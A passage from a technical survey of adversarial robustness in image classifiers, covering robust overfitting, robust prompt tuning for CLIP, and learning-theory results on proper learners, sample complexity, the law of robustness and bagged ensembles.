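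Two further results support their explanation more directly. First, robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation bound was small, as one would expect if large changes make the labels unsuitable. Second, two networks trained from different random starts largely agreed on which training pictures were hard. The Kendall rank correlation between their losses was 0.85, which means they agreed on which picture had the higher loss in about 92% of all pairs. Hardness therefore seems to be mostly a property of the picture, though this does not prove that memorising hard pictures causes the decline.

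Dong and colleagues also tested the idea by penalising the network for departing from a running average of its own earlier predictions, which discourages sudden confidence on hard pictures. The fall in accuracy under AutoAttack shrank from 5.9 points to 1.0. This fits the memorisation account, but the penalty could have helped for other reasons. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares how networks learn hard examples with and without attacks. It concludes that adversarial training learns them mainly by memorisation, and that these examples become harder to learn as the bound grows.

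*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to label noise. Altering an image changes the probability that each label is correct, but training keeps the original label, so some of the labels are in effect noise. On this account, robust overfitting is the first part of a double descent over time, and test error would eventually fall again if training continued.

Label noise can also explain why ordinary accuracy hardly suffers. Suppose one training picture of a ship is labelled "truck". To fit it, the network has to classify a small region among the ships as "truck". Few new pictures of ships will land inside that region, but many may lie close enough for an attacker to push them in. In experiments with deliberately wrong labels, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that adversarial error rose sharply as the share of wrong labels grew, while ordinary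 test error rose much more slowly. Those labels were wrong for the original pictures, whereas Dong and colleagues claim only that correct labels become unsuitable after an attack.

### Sharp minima and lost features

A second kind of explanation concerns the network's final parameters. A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measured the flatness of the loss under attack. Flatness decreased markedly during robust overfitting, so early stopping in effect picks a flatter minimum. Training methods that gave higher adversarial accuracy also led to flatter minima.

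These are correlations, and a sharp minimum may be a symptom of memorisation instead of a separate cause. Still, flatness with respect to the parameters was more reliable than three other measures when Dong and colleagues compared networks trained on true and random labels. Two of the others were based on the size of the parameters, and one on the curvature of the loss around each picture. All four measures should be lower when the gap is smaller, but these three sometimes gave networks with random labels a better score than networks with true ones.

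Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, suggest that networks lose useful features late in training. Some features belong to several classes, as wheels belong to both cars and trucks. Wheels help tell a car from a frog or a ship, but they also raise the score for "truck". Early in training, the benefit outweighs this drawback. Once the loss on the training pictures is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. It then has fewer useful features for classifying new pictures that an attacker has altered.

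To test this, Wei and colleagues worked out how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to the score of the true class, averaged over attacked test pictures of that class. They compared these contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. A high total means that the classes rely on many of the same features. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the results were:

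| Point in training | Similarity between classes | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9 |
| Best checkpoint | 25.6 | 47.8 |
| Last checkpoint | 9.0 | 42.5 |

Similarity peaked at the best checkpoint and then fell sharply. Wei and colleagues found a similar drop on CIFAR-100, on TinyImageNet, under l2 perturbations, and with a different network architecture. In ordinary training, the similarities hardly changed late in the run. After catastrophic overfitting, total similarity was only 2.1 and adversarial accuracy was close to zero.

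Shared features can explain only part of the decline, however. The last checkpoint had about half the similarity of the network at epoch 10 but was 5.6 points more robust. Wei and colleagues think that memorisation also contributes.

Robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation bound grows to about 8/255, then weakens at larger bounds. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, adversarial accuracy after the best checkpoint fell by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. The drop in similarity also shrank, from 16.6 to 10.2 and 9.1. A simple label-noise theory has trouble explaining this, because if larger changes make the labels less suitable, overfitting should keep getting worse. Their account does explain it, because at large bounds the networks had learned fewer shared features to begin with and so had fewer to lose.

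*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective instead. In standard adversarial training, the attacker maximises the same smooth loss that the trainer minimises, but a higher loss does not always mean a misclassification. In the alternative, the attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong label's score exceeds the true label's, while the trainer still minimises a smooth loss. This eliminated robust overfitting in the thesis's experiments. If the result holds more widely, memorisation and lost features may describe how robustness declines under one particular objective, and the decline may not be inherent to robust training.

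### New classes and new attacks

So far, new data has meant fresh examples from the same distribution D, with the attacker limited to the same perturbation set. A deployed classifier may also encounter images from a different distribution, or attacks not included in its training. A small robust generalisation gap guarantees nothing about its accuracy in either case.

Vision-language models can classify pictures into classes they never trained on, which makes it easy to test them under an extreme change of distribution. CLIP, the best known, was trained on about 400 million captioned pictures. It turns the picture and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into lists of numbers and picks the class whose phrase best matches the picture. Adversarial prompt tuning adapts such a model with little compute by replacing the words around the class name with adjustable numbers and training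 only those numbers on attacked pictures.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, split the classes of 11 datasets into two groups. They tuned prompts on 16 pictures from each class in the first group, then attacked test pictures from both groups with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. For comparison, they used TeCoA, a robustly trained version of CLIP, with handwritten prompts and no tuning on these datasets. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

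| Method | Seen classes, unaltered | Seen classes, attacked | New classes, unaltered | New classes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, handwritten prompts | 44.51 | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 |
| Adversarial prompt tuning | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |

TeCoA was slightly more robust on the new classes than on the seen ones, so the new classes were not harder in themselves. Compared with TeCoA, prompt tuning was 12.8 points more robust on seen classes but 5.2 points less robust on new ones. The contrast between seen and new classes was greatest on a satellite image dataset, where the tuned prompts had 54.81% adversarial accuracy on seen classes and 5.33% on new ones.

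Unlike in robust overfitting, the loss under attack on one of the datasets stayed stable for test images of the seen classes while it rose for the new classes. Early stopping based on a validation set of seen classes would therefore not detect the problem. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts, which are features that separate the training classes well but are meaningless for others. In a two-feature example, they placed the training classes 3 units apart on a meaningful feature and 6 units apart on a shortcut. Adversarial prompt tuning relied mainly on the shortcut, and when the new classes reversed it, adversarial accuracy fell to 0%. A version of their method, designed to avoid shortcuts, reached 17.76% on the new classes of the real datasets, only 1.6 points above TeCoA.

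One kind of "new attack" is a better search through the same perturbation set, which can only reveal adversarial examples that already existed. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues trained their prompts on three-step PGD and tested them with both PGD and AutoAttack. On the new classes of ten datasets, ordinary adversarial prompt tuning had an accuracy of 9.83% under PGD and 8.56% under AutoAttack. The lower figure is a more accurate measurement of the network's robustness, which has not changed.

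If the perturbation set changes between training and testing, the attacker can use images that training never covered. For example, an l2 perturbation of size 128/255, the bound Rice and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, can change a single colour value by half its range. A network trained only against l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 was not trained on such images, so its test accuracy under l-infinity attacks does not show how well it would resist them.

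## Why a perfect robust fit can fail on new data

The gaps in the last section come from imperfect training, which may miss adversarial examples or end with a poor network. A robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM) has neither defect, but it can still fail badly on new examples from the same distribution. Learning theory offers several explanations, which differ in whether voting, more data or more parameters would help.

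### What a learning guarantee promises

If we fix a classifier in advance, its error on a large random sample will be close to its error on the distribution D. But training uses the sample to choose the classifier, so it may choose one that did well by luck. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, the error on the sample is within ε of the error on D for every classifier in the class F at once, including whichever one training returns.

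Whether this happens depends on how flexible F is. For two labels, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that F can label in every possible way. Suppose a university admits every applicant whose test score is above some threshold. With one applicant, a suitable threshold gives either decision. With two, no threshold admits the lower scorer and rejects the higher one, so threshold rules have VC dimension 1. Rules that admit every applicant whose score is within an interval have VC dimension 2, because no interval admits the outer two of three applicants and rejects the middle one.

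A class of VC dimension v can label n points in at most (en/v)^v ways when n is at least v. For example, thresholds can split 100 applicants with different scores in only 101 ways, out of about 10^30 possible labelings. With so few labelings available, a bad classifier is unlikely to do well on the sample by luck. A sample of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough for uniform convergence, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a sample error within ε of its true error.

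The sample complexity of a learning problem is the smallest number of examples with which some learner can, for every D and with probability at least 1 − δ, return a classifier whose error is within ε of the best in F. For ordinary error, it is finite whenever v is finite, and the learner only needs to return a member of F with the fewest training errors. Such a learner is proper, meaning it always returns a member of F. An improper learner may return something else, such as a vote over several members of F.

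For robust error, we have to count patterns of robust mistakes instead of patterns of labels. Montasser's 2023 thesis explains that this number is bounded if every perturbation set has at most k members. The n examples then have at most nk perturbed versions, F can label these in at most (enk/v)^v ways, and the labels determine the robust mistakes. The VC dimension of the mistake patterns is therefore at most of order v log k. For a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, the base-2 logarithm of k is about 12,600, so an RERM might need thousands of times as many examples as an ordinary learner. If colour values can be any real numbers, k is infinite and the argument gives no bound.

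### A class with private mistakes

Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 whose robust mistakes can form any pattern. For example, given m pictures of cats whose perturbation sets do not overlap, the class contains one classifier for every subset of the pictures that is robustly wrong on exactly that subset. This classifier labels one altered version of each picture in the subset "dog" and every other input "cat". No other classifier in the class mislabels those altered versions. They never include the original pictures, so every classifier labels all the originals correctly.

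To see that the VC dimension is 1, take any two inputs:

- If one of them is not private to any classifier, every classifier labels it "cat".
- If both are private to the same classifier, that classifier labels both "dog" and all the others label both "cat", so they never get different labels.
- If they are private to different classifiers, no classifier labels both "dog".

In each case, at least one of the four label combinations is missing. But the classifiers produce all 2^m patterns of robust mistakes on the m pictures, one per classifier.

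Montasser and colleagues use 3n such pictures to make learners that see n examples fail. They keep only the classifiers that are robustly wrong on exactly n of the pictures. The distribution D is uniform over 2n of the pictures, and the learner does not know which 2n. One of the classifiers is robustly wrong only on the other n, so it has no robust error under D.

With n = 2 there are six pictures. Suppose D covers pictures 1 to 4 and the sample contains pictures 1 and 2. Six classifiers are robustly right on both:

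| Pictures on which the classifier is robustly wrong | Robust error on the sample | Robust error on D |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 25% |
| 3 and 6 | 0 | 25% |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 25% |
| 4 and 6 | 0 | 25% |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 50% |

An RERM may return any of the six classifiers. The sample contains no information about which two of pictures 3 to 6 belong to D, so no rule for choosing a classifier beats a random choice on average over the possible distributions. The average robust error is 25%, although all six have zero ordinary error.

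The same reasoning works for every n. The sample covers at most n of the 2n pictures in D, so each unseen picture belongs to D with probability at least 1/2. An RERM's classifier is wrong on n unseen pictures. On average, at least n/2 of these are in D, so its expected robust error is at least 1/4. For n = 100 the figure is about 27%, because some of the 100 draws repeat earlier ones.

### The impossibility theorem and its limits

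To cover all sample sizes with a single class, Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many groups of pictures, one for each n. They make every classifier mislabel the originals in all groups except its own, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from the wrong group. The VC dimension remains 1. For every proper learner and every n, there is then a distribution with two properties:

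- some classifier in F has no robust error on it;
- with probability at least 1/7 over the n training examples, the learner's classifier has a robust error above 1/8.

The constants 1/8 and 1/7 follow from the average robust error of 1/4. If the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability p, its mean is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. The theorem covers every rule that returns a member of F, so it still applies if the rule minimises a smooth loss or penalises large parameters.

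The distribution may depend on n, however. For any single distribution in the construction, more data eventually helps, because an RERM has no robust error once the sample contains all 2n pictures. With n = 100, collecting them all takes about 1,200 draws on average. The theorem shows that no number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every distribution.

This example also doesn't show that the class is impossible to learn robustly. A classifier that labels everything "cat" has no robust error on any of these distributions, but it does not belong to F. A majority vote over any three different classifiers for the same group of pictures is also robustly correct on every picture in the group, since no two of the three err on the same version. Montasser and colleagues proved more generally that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension.

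The construction also differs from real networks. Its classifiers for the same group of pictures err only on isolated, hand-picked versions of those pictures, and no two err on the same version, whereas one perturbation often fools several real networks. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learners are at a disadvantage for any neural network class of practical interest.

The construction also needs very large perturbation sets, because each set must contain a separate perturbed input for every classifier that is wrong somewhere in it. A CIFAR-10 perturbation set at 8/255 is large enough for sample sizes up to about 4,500. Classes with a higher VC dimension can combine several copies of the construction, so this limit does little to rule out the failure for large networks.

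Tolerant learning compares the learner with the best classifier under a somewhat larger limit than the attacker's, rather than with one that need only be robust up to the attacker's limit. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a proof that proper learning still fails in general under this relaxation, even for classes of VC dimension 1. They also cite work in which a variant of RERM succeeds under it, given some further geometric conditions.

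### When robustness needs more data

Voting solves the cat problem because no two classifiers for the same group misclassify the same version of its pictures. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a different setting, no learning algorithm can produce a robust classifier from too little data, even if it outputs an ensemble.

Their data have two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An example is

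x = yθ + noise,

where θ is an unknown list of d numbers with l2 length √d, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The noise may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so it can far exceed the typical size of θ's coordinates, which is 1. A single training example is still enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. The learner sets w = yx and gives a new example the sign of the weighted sum Σ w_i x_i.

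Suppose d is one million, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 15.8. Then w is almost entirely noise. But on a new example, the noise in w is independent of the noise in x, so the million products of the two largely cancel. The products of the true coordinates all have the right sign and add up to one million, while the standard deviation of the whole sum is only about a quarter of a million. The classifier is therefore wrong on fewer than one new example in 10,000.

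An l-infinity attacker does not have to rely on chance. By moving every coordinate by 0.25 in the direction that hurts most, the attacker lowers the sum by 0.25 × Σ|w_i|, and the noise in w no longer cancels. The learner can reduce this noise by averaging yx over n training examples:

| Training examples | Mean size of w's coordinates | Typical sum before the attack | Reduction by the attack | Robust error |
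|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 1.00 million | 3.16 million | almost 100% |
| 10 | 4.1 | 1.00 million | 1.02 million | about 60% |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1.00 million | 0.73 million | almost 0% |

A learner that knew θ exactly would lose only 0.25 million to the attack.

Schmidt and colleagues show that order ε²√d examples are enough for robustness to changes of up to ε, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also show that when θ is itself drawn at random, every algorithm given fewer than order ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, about as bad as always giving the same answer. At a fixed ε, a hundred times as many dimensions therefore require roughly ten times as many examples, while ordinary learning still needs only one. The lower-bound proof uses only one perturbation per class, whatever the classifier, so voting gives an ensemble no advantage over its members.

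This is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof that robustness does not increase the order of the sample complexity if the learner may be improper, because sample complexity concerns the hardest distribution. Linear classifiers of this kind have VC dimension d, so ordinary learning in a million dimensions can require on the order of a million examples. Both ordinary and robust learning need far fewer on the Gaussian data, which are unusually easy for ordinary learning and less easy for robust learning.

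How many extra examples robust learning needs also depends on the type of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Ordinary learning again takes one example, while robust linear classifiers need at least on the order of ε²d/log d. Rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is then enough for robust learning too. The same effect made thresholding so useful on the MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white.

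In the Gaussian case, the additional examples don't need labels either. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that a robust classifier can be learned from one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples determine θ up to its sign, and the labelled example determines the sign.

### The law of robustness

A third explanation concerns the number of parameters. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) consider functions that output a number and must fit noisy labels between −1 and 1. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of l2 distance between inputs. If L is small, a small perturbation cannot change the output much.

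Their law applies to functions that fit n training examples more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. If the examples have d dimensions and the class has p parameters, then for a given amount of overfitting, and up to logarithmic factors,

L ≥ order √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training pictures, each with d = 3,072 input values. A model that fits them with one parameter per picture must have a Lipschitz constant L of order 55. Keeping L of order 1 takes of order nd parameters, or about 154 million.

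The proof starts with a single function f, fixed before the data is drawn, and labels that are +1 or −1 at random. It assumes isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function stays close to its mean on almost all inputs. More precisely, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by at least t is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. To fit the labels, f must be near +1 on about half the examples and near −1 on the rest, so it must be far from its mean on many of them. Ignoring constants, this happens with probability at most exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions, so probably none of them fits unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

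The law depends on each of its premises. Without noise in the labels, a small class might contain a smooth function that is right everywhere, which would make the law false. The law also does not apply to a function that does not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggest early stopping as a way around the law, and cite experiments by Rice and colleagues in support.

The law also assumes that the parameters are not enormous. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unbounded parameters that violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law for two-layer networks without this assumption, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. A smooth fit with such a network therefore takes about one neuron per training example.

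The factor d depends on the assumption of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption for inputs from a bounded region and obtains a weaker bound, of order √(n/p). The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters, but for CIFAR-10 n^(1/d) is 1.004, which is hardly a constraint.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows more frequent large deviations. The original bound still holds when p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. For larger p the bound weakens and would permit a smooth fit with order n√d parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is about 2.8 million instead of 154 million. Peter also constructs distributions for which the weaker bound is the best possible up to a constant, at least when the parameters vastly outnumber the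 examples. The claim that smooth fitting takes nd parameters therefore depends heavily on how the inputs are distributed.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, though they called the comparison highly speculative. MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, so they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and predicted one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, they predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had between 100 million and one billion.

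Even with enough parameters, a model may not be robust. Peter cites a 2023 analysis of random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. These models remained sensitive to small changes in their input however many parameters they had, while another kind of model became robust at about nd parameters.

### From smoothness to new data

The law relates fit on the training data to smoothness, and neither is the same as robust error on new data. Bubeck and Sellke described the connection to robust error on new data as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (2026) makes some progress on it with a short argument about squared loss.

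Let σ² now stand for the variance of the noise in the labels, T for the average squared loss on the unaltered training examples, and ρ for the attacker's l2 limit. No function can have an expected squared loss below σ² on new data, and an attack can only raise the loss. On the training data, an attack can increase the distance between output and label by at most Lρ. Hence

robust loss on D − robust loss on S ≥ σ² − (√T + Lρ)².

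With σ² = 0.25, T = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The argument needs only noisy labels, a fit below the noise level and a small enough Lρ. It shows that a smooth function that overfits must have a robust gap. But the lower bound shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 0.21 with no attack to zero at Lρ = 0.3, so it cannot explain why robust gaps are so much larger than ordinary ones.

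The same paper derives lower bounds on L from this inequality. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). For functions with small robust loss, the bound also depends on the attacker's limit. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, so the link to the original law is only partial.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend the law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another and so have no useful Lipschitz constant. They replace smoothness with the average l2 distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. Their main assumptions are isoperimetry, a finite class, and that even its best classifier makes some ordinary errors. If a classifier's training error is clearly below that best possible error, its average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)), where p is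 the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. This holds for p of at least n and large d, so a large average distance again takes about nd parameters.

They also prove that the gap in ordinary error shrinks as the average distance grows. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had both larger distances and higher test accuracy. A large average distance does not guarantee low robust error, however, because the average can be 1 even if half the pictures lie right next to a boundary.

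These noise-based arguments do not apply to the cat pictures, where the labels contain no noise and the classifiers have no ordinary error. An RERM fails there because the sample gives no way to tell a robust classifier from one with mistakes of its own elsewhere. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that combining many RERMs may nevertheless work somewhat like adding parameters to a single model, although no one has proved the two equivalent.

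## Bagging robust classifiers to guarantee robustness on new data

No two classifiers for the same group of cat pictures err on the same version, so a majority vote over any three of them is robust. A robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM), which returns only one classifier, can fail. But this voting approach depends on knowing the structure of the class. A general learner needs a procedure that produces suitable classifiers for every class of finite VC dimension, and a proof that their vote is robust on new data.

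Below, d is the VC dimension of the class F, n is the number of training examples, and labels are binary. Unless stated otherwise, some classifier in F has zero robust error on the distribution D.

### Boosting with sample compression

Montasser and colleagues gave the first general procedure in 2019, in the same paper that proved that proper learners can fail. It has four steps:

1. Run RERM on every small subset of the training examples, where "small" means a constant multiple of d. This gives a long but finite list of classifiers.
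2. Collect all the altered versions of all the training pictures, and merge versions that every classifier on the list labels in the same way. A finite number remains, even if the perturbation sets are infinite.
3. Run a boosting algorithm on these versions. For any weighting of them, some classifier on the list is right on more than two thirds of the weight, so boosting finds a vote in which at least 5/9 of the members are right on every version.
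4. Draw a smaller number of members at random from this vote, enough to keep the majority right everywhere. The number needed is of the order of d*, the dual VC dimension of F, which a later subsection explains.

Each member depends on about d training examples, so about d × d* examples determine the whole vote. This property, called sample compression, is what carries robustness over to new data. Suppose k of the n examples determine a classifier that is robustly right on the other n − k. At most n^k classifiers can arise this way, and one with robust error ε is right on all the other examples with probability only (1 − ε)^(n − k). A robust error far above k ln(n)/n is therefore unlikely. With k of order d × d*, the vote's robust error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

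( d d* log n + log(1/δ) ) / n.

The size of the perturbation sets doesn't appear in this bound. However, d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so the number of examples needed may grow exponentially with d. For d = 10, the product d × d* can reach 20,470. The number of RERM calls is of order n^d, which is 10^30 for n = 1,000 examples and d = 10.

### Voting over bootstrap samples

In August 2026 Montasser showed that bagging, a much simpler method, needs far fewer examples. To train each member, the learner

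- picks a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1;
- draws t examples at random, with replacement, from the first t training examples;
- runs RERM on the result.

The learner repeats this of order d* + log(1/δ) times and takes a majority vote. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's robust error is at most a constant times

( d + log(1/δ) ) / n.

The dual VC dimension now affects only the number of ensemble members, not the number of training examples. The bound also holds for any perturbation sets, whereas the guarantee for a single RERM weakens as the sets grow.

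The proof reduces the problem to ordinary learning. Suppose that, before drawing any training data, we choose one altered version φ(x) of every picture x. If we test RERM only on these versions, it is an ordinary learner, because it labels the chosen version of every training picture correctly and the VC dimension is still at most d. Let p(z) be the probability that an RERM trained on a fresh sample mislabels z. A known theorem about ordinary learning then bounds the mean of p(φ(x))² over new pictures by cd/n for some constant c.

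This holds for every φ chosen in advance, including the one that picks, for each picture, the version with the highest p. For a single RERM, the worst version depends on its training sample, so no φ chosen in advance can describe it. For a vote over many RERMs trained on fresh samples, the version that matters is the one most of them misclassify. The vote can fail on a picture only if p is at least 1/2 at some version, which makes p² at least 1/4. This happens for at most a fraction 4cd/n of new pictures.

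A learner has only one sample, so it uses bootstrap samples instead of fresh ones. Montasser applies the result to the distribution that picks one of the n training examples at random. Suppose we leave one example out, and the majority vote of classifiers trained on bootstrap samples of the others mislabels some perturbed version of it. Then at least half of those classifiers err on that version. A bootstrap sample of n − 1 draws from all n examples misses the left-out example with probability at least 1/e, so at least 1/(2e), or about 18%, of the classifiers trained on such samples also err on that version. By the bound on p², this can happen for only order d of the n examples. A new example is equivalent to one left out of training, so the expected robust error is of order d/n. Averaging over different values of t turns this into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.

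### The leave-one-out proof

In a September 2026 paper, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same bound with a different kind of bagging and a shorter proof. Their method, binomial bagging, trains each classifier by running RERM on a random subset that includes each training example with probability 1/2, and the classifiers then vote. The exact form of the method runs RERM on all 2^n subsets of the n training examples.

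The proof is easiest to follow for one group of the cat pictures. If example i is left out and the vote over subsets of the remaining examples mislabels a version z_i of it, then at least half of the 2^(n−1) subsets without i produce a classifier that errs at z_i. Only one classifier in the class errs there, so at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets produce that classifier. An RERM is robustly right on every example in its subset, so these subsets must omit every example on which the classifier is robustly wrong. If there are r such examples, at most a fraction 2^(−r) of all subsets omit them all. Since at least a quarter do, r is at most 2.

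At most four classifiers can each account for a quarter of the subsets, so at most 4 × 2 = 8 examples fail the leave-one-out test. With 100 training examples, the vote's expected robust error is so at most 8/101, or about 8%. A single RERM has an average robust error of about 27% in the hard cases built from the same class.

In a general class, different classifiers may share mistakes, so the proof counts patterns of mistakes instead. Let q be the number of examples that fail the leave-one-out test. For each of these examples, we fix one version z_i, called a witness, at which the vote without that example is wrong.

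1. **Many subsets err often.** At least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that errs at any given witness, so the average subset errs at q/4 or more witnesses. No subset errs at more than q. It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets err at q/5 or more witnesses, since otherwise the average would be below q/4.
2. **Few patterns exist.** A class of VC dimension d can label q fixed points in at most (eq/d)^d ways when q is at least d. The same limit applies to patterns of errors at the witnesses. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least a fraction 1/(16 (eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
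3. **A subset gets its own examples right.** Every subset that produces this pattern has to omit all the examples on which the pattern shows an error. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets omit that many specified examples.

Putting the last two steps together gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

For d = 1, the two sides compare as follows:

| Failed examples q | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
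| 20 | 16 | 870 |
| 40 | 256 | 1,740 |
| 60 | 4,096 | 2,610 |

The left side grows exponentially and overtakes the right side before q reaches 60. For larger d, the inequality is likewise false for all q ≥ 60d, so at most 60d examples can fail, however large the sample is.

The second step requires witnesses that stay the same for all subsets, and voting provides them because the vote's witnesses depend on all its members together. If we instead test a single RERM trained on every example except i, we learn from its error at z_i about only one of the 2^n subsets, and the first step no longer works.

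To apply the result to new data, we can treat the n training examples and one test example as n + 1 draws, with the test example chosen from them at random. The expected robust error of the vote is then at most 60d/(n + 1), which is 1% for d = 1 and 5,999 training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ by building such votes from the first t examples, for many values of t, and taking a vote over the votes. This bound is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. No algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor, because this is already true of ordinary learning, the special case in which each perturbation set contains only the original picture.

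The same proof shows that some classes don't need an improper learner. Suppose there is a number k such that, for any collection of classifiers from F, some member of F agrees with their majority vote on every input where less than 1/k of the collection disagrees with that vote. The learner can then output that member instead of the vote. For constant δ, it needs on the order of k d log(k)/ε examples to reach a robust error of ε. The class of cat classifiers that no proper learner can robustly learn can't have such a k, because this result would then contradict the impossibility theorem.

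### When no classifier is perfect

If every classifier in F has some robust error, an RERM may be wrong even on its training examples, and the third step of the proof fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore replace the majority vote with a threshold learned from data. If the labels are "cat" and "dog", for example, the learner computes the share of members that predict "cat", averages this share over votes built from the first t examples, and predicts "cat" if the average reaches the threshold. It chooses the threshold with the lowest robust error on held-out data, about a third of the total.

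The new proof compares the examples each subset keeps with those it omits. An RERM makes no more robust mistakes on the kept examples than the best classifier for the whole sample does. It may make more mistakes at the fixed witnesses on the omitted examples, but the average excess is at most of order √(dn). Ignoring a small part α of the loss on each example replaces this term with one of order d/α, which doesn't grow with n. The proof averages over thresholds to get from shares to labels. This is similar to how Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' result for two labels allows a deterministic rule to match a random draw.

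Let R* be the lowest robust error on D that any classifier in F can achieve. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's robust error is at most

R* + C [ √( R* (d + log(1/δ))/n ) + (d + log(1/δ))/n ],

where C is a constant. Montasser also covers this case, by reducing it to the one with a perfect classifier, but the reduction costs logarithmic factors. His bound on the excess over R* is of order

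√( (d log² n + log(1/δ))/n ).

For d = 100, n = 100,000 and R* = 10%, the first bound adds about 1 percentage point to R* and the second adds about 36, ignoring the constants and the δ terms.

The 2026 bounds are consistent with the finding of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning on their Gaussian data, because the bounds must hold even for the hardest distribution. For linear classifiers in one million dimensions, the bound 60d/(n + 1) gives no guarantee until there are about 60 million examples, while about 20 were enough for robustness on the Gaussian data.

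### How many classifiers the vote needs

A practical learner can't run RERM on all 2^n subsets, so it has to sample them. The number of ensemble members it needs depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which reverses the roles of classifiers and inputs. A single input divides a set of classifiers into those that answer "cat" and those that answer "dog". The dual VC dimension is the size of the largest set of classifiers that different inputs can divide in every possible way.

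For rules that admit applicants above a threshold, d* is 1, because the stricter of two rules never admits a score that the more lenient one rejects. For rules that admit scores within an interval, d* is 2. Two overlapping intervals can produce all four combinations of admitting and rejecting, but three intervals divide the line into at most seven regions, too few for all eight combinations. Montasser notes that d* equals d for linear classifiers and is at most a polynomial in d for networks of threshold units. In the worst case, d* is 2^(d+1) − 1.

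At any given input, a modest random sample of members gives a good estimate of the share of members that err. But an attacker can search all of U(x) for an input where the estimate is poor, so the estimate must be accurate at every input at once. This is uniform convergence again, with members in place of training examples and inputs in place of classifiers. A sample of order (d* + log(1/δ))/τ² members is enough to estimate every share to within τ. The sampled vote then agrees with the full vote wherever the full vote leads by a clear margin, and both 2026 proofs show that the margin is clear on most new examples.

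Some classes also require this many RERM calls. For every d and every sample size, Montasser constructs a family of classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which d* − 1 calls are not enough. However the learner uses the classifiers it receives, its robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least 1/3 for some class in the family and some distribution, even though a perfect classifier exists.

The case d = 1 shows why. Here d* is 3, and at most one classifier in the class errs at any given altered version. Suppose the learner has called RERM twice and received classifiers A and B:

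| Altered version | True label | A | B | Every other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| v | dog | dog | cat | dog |

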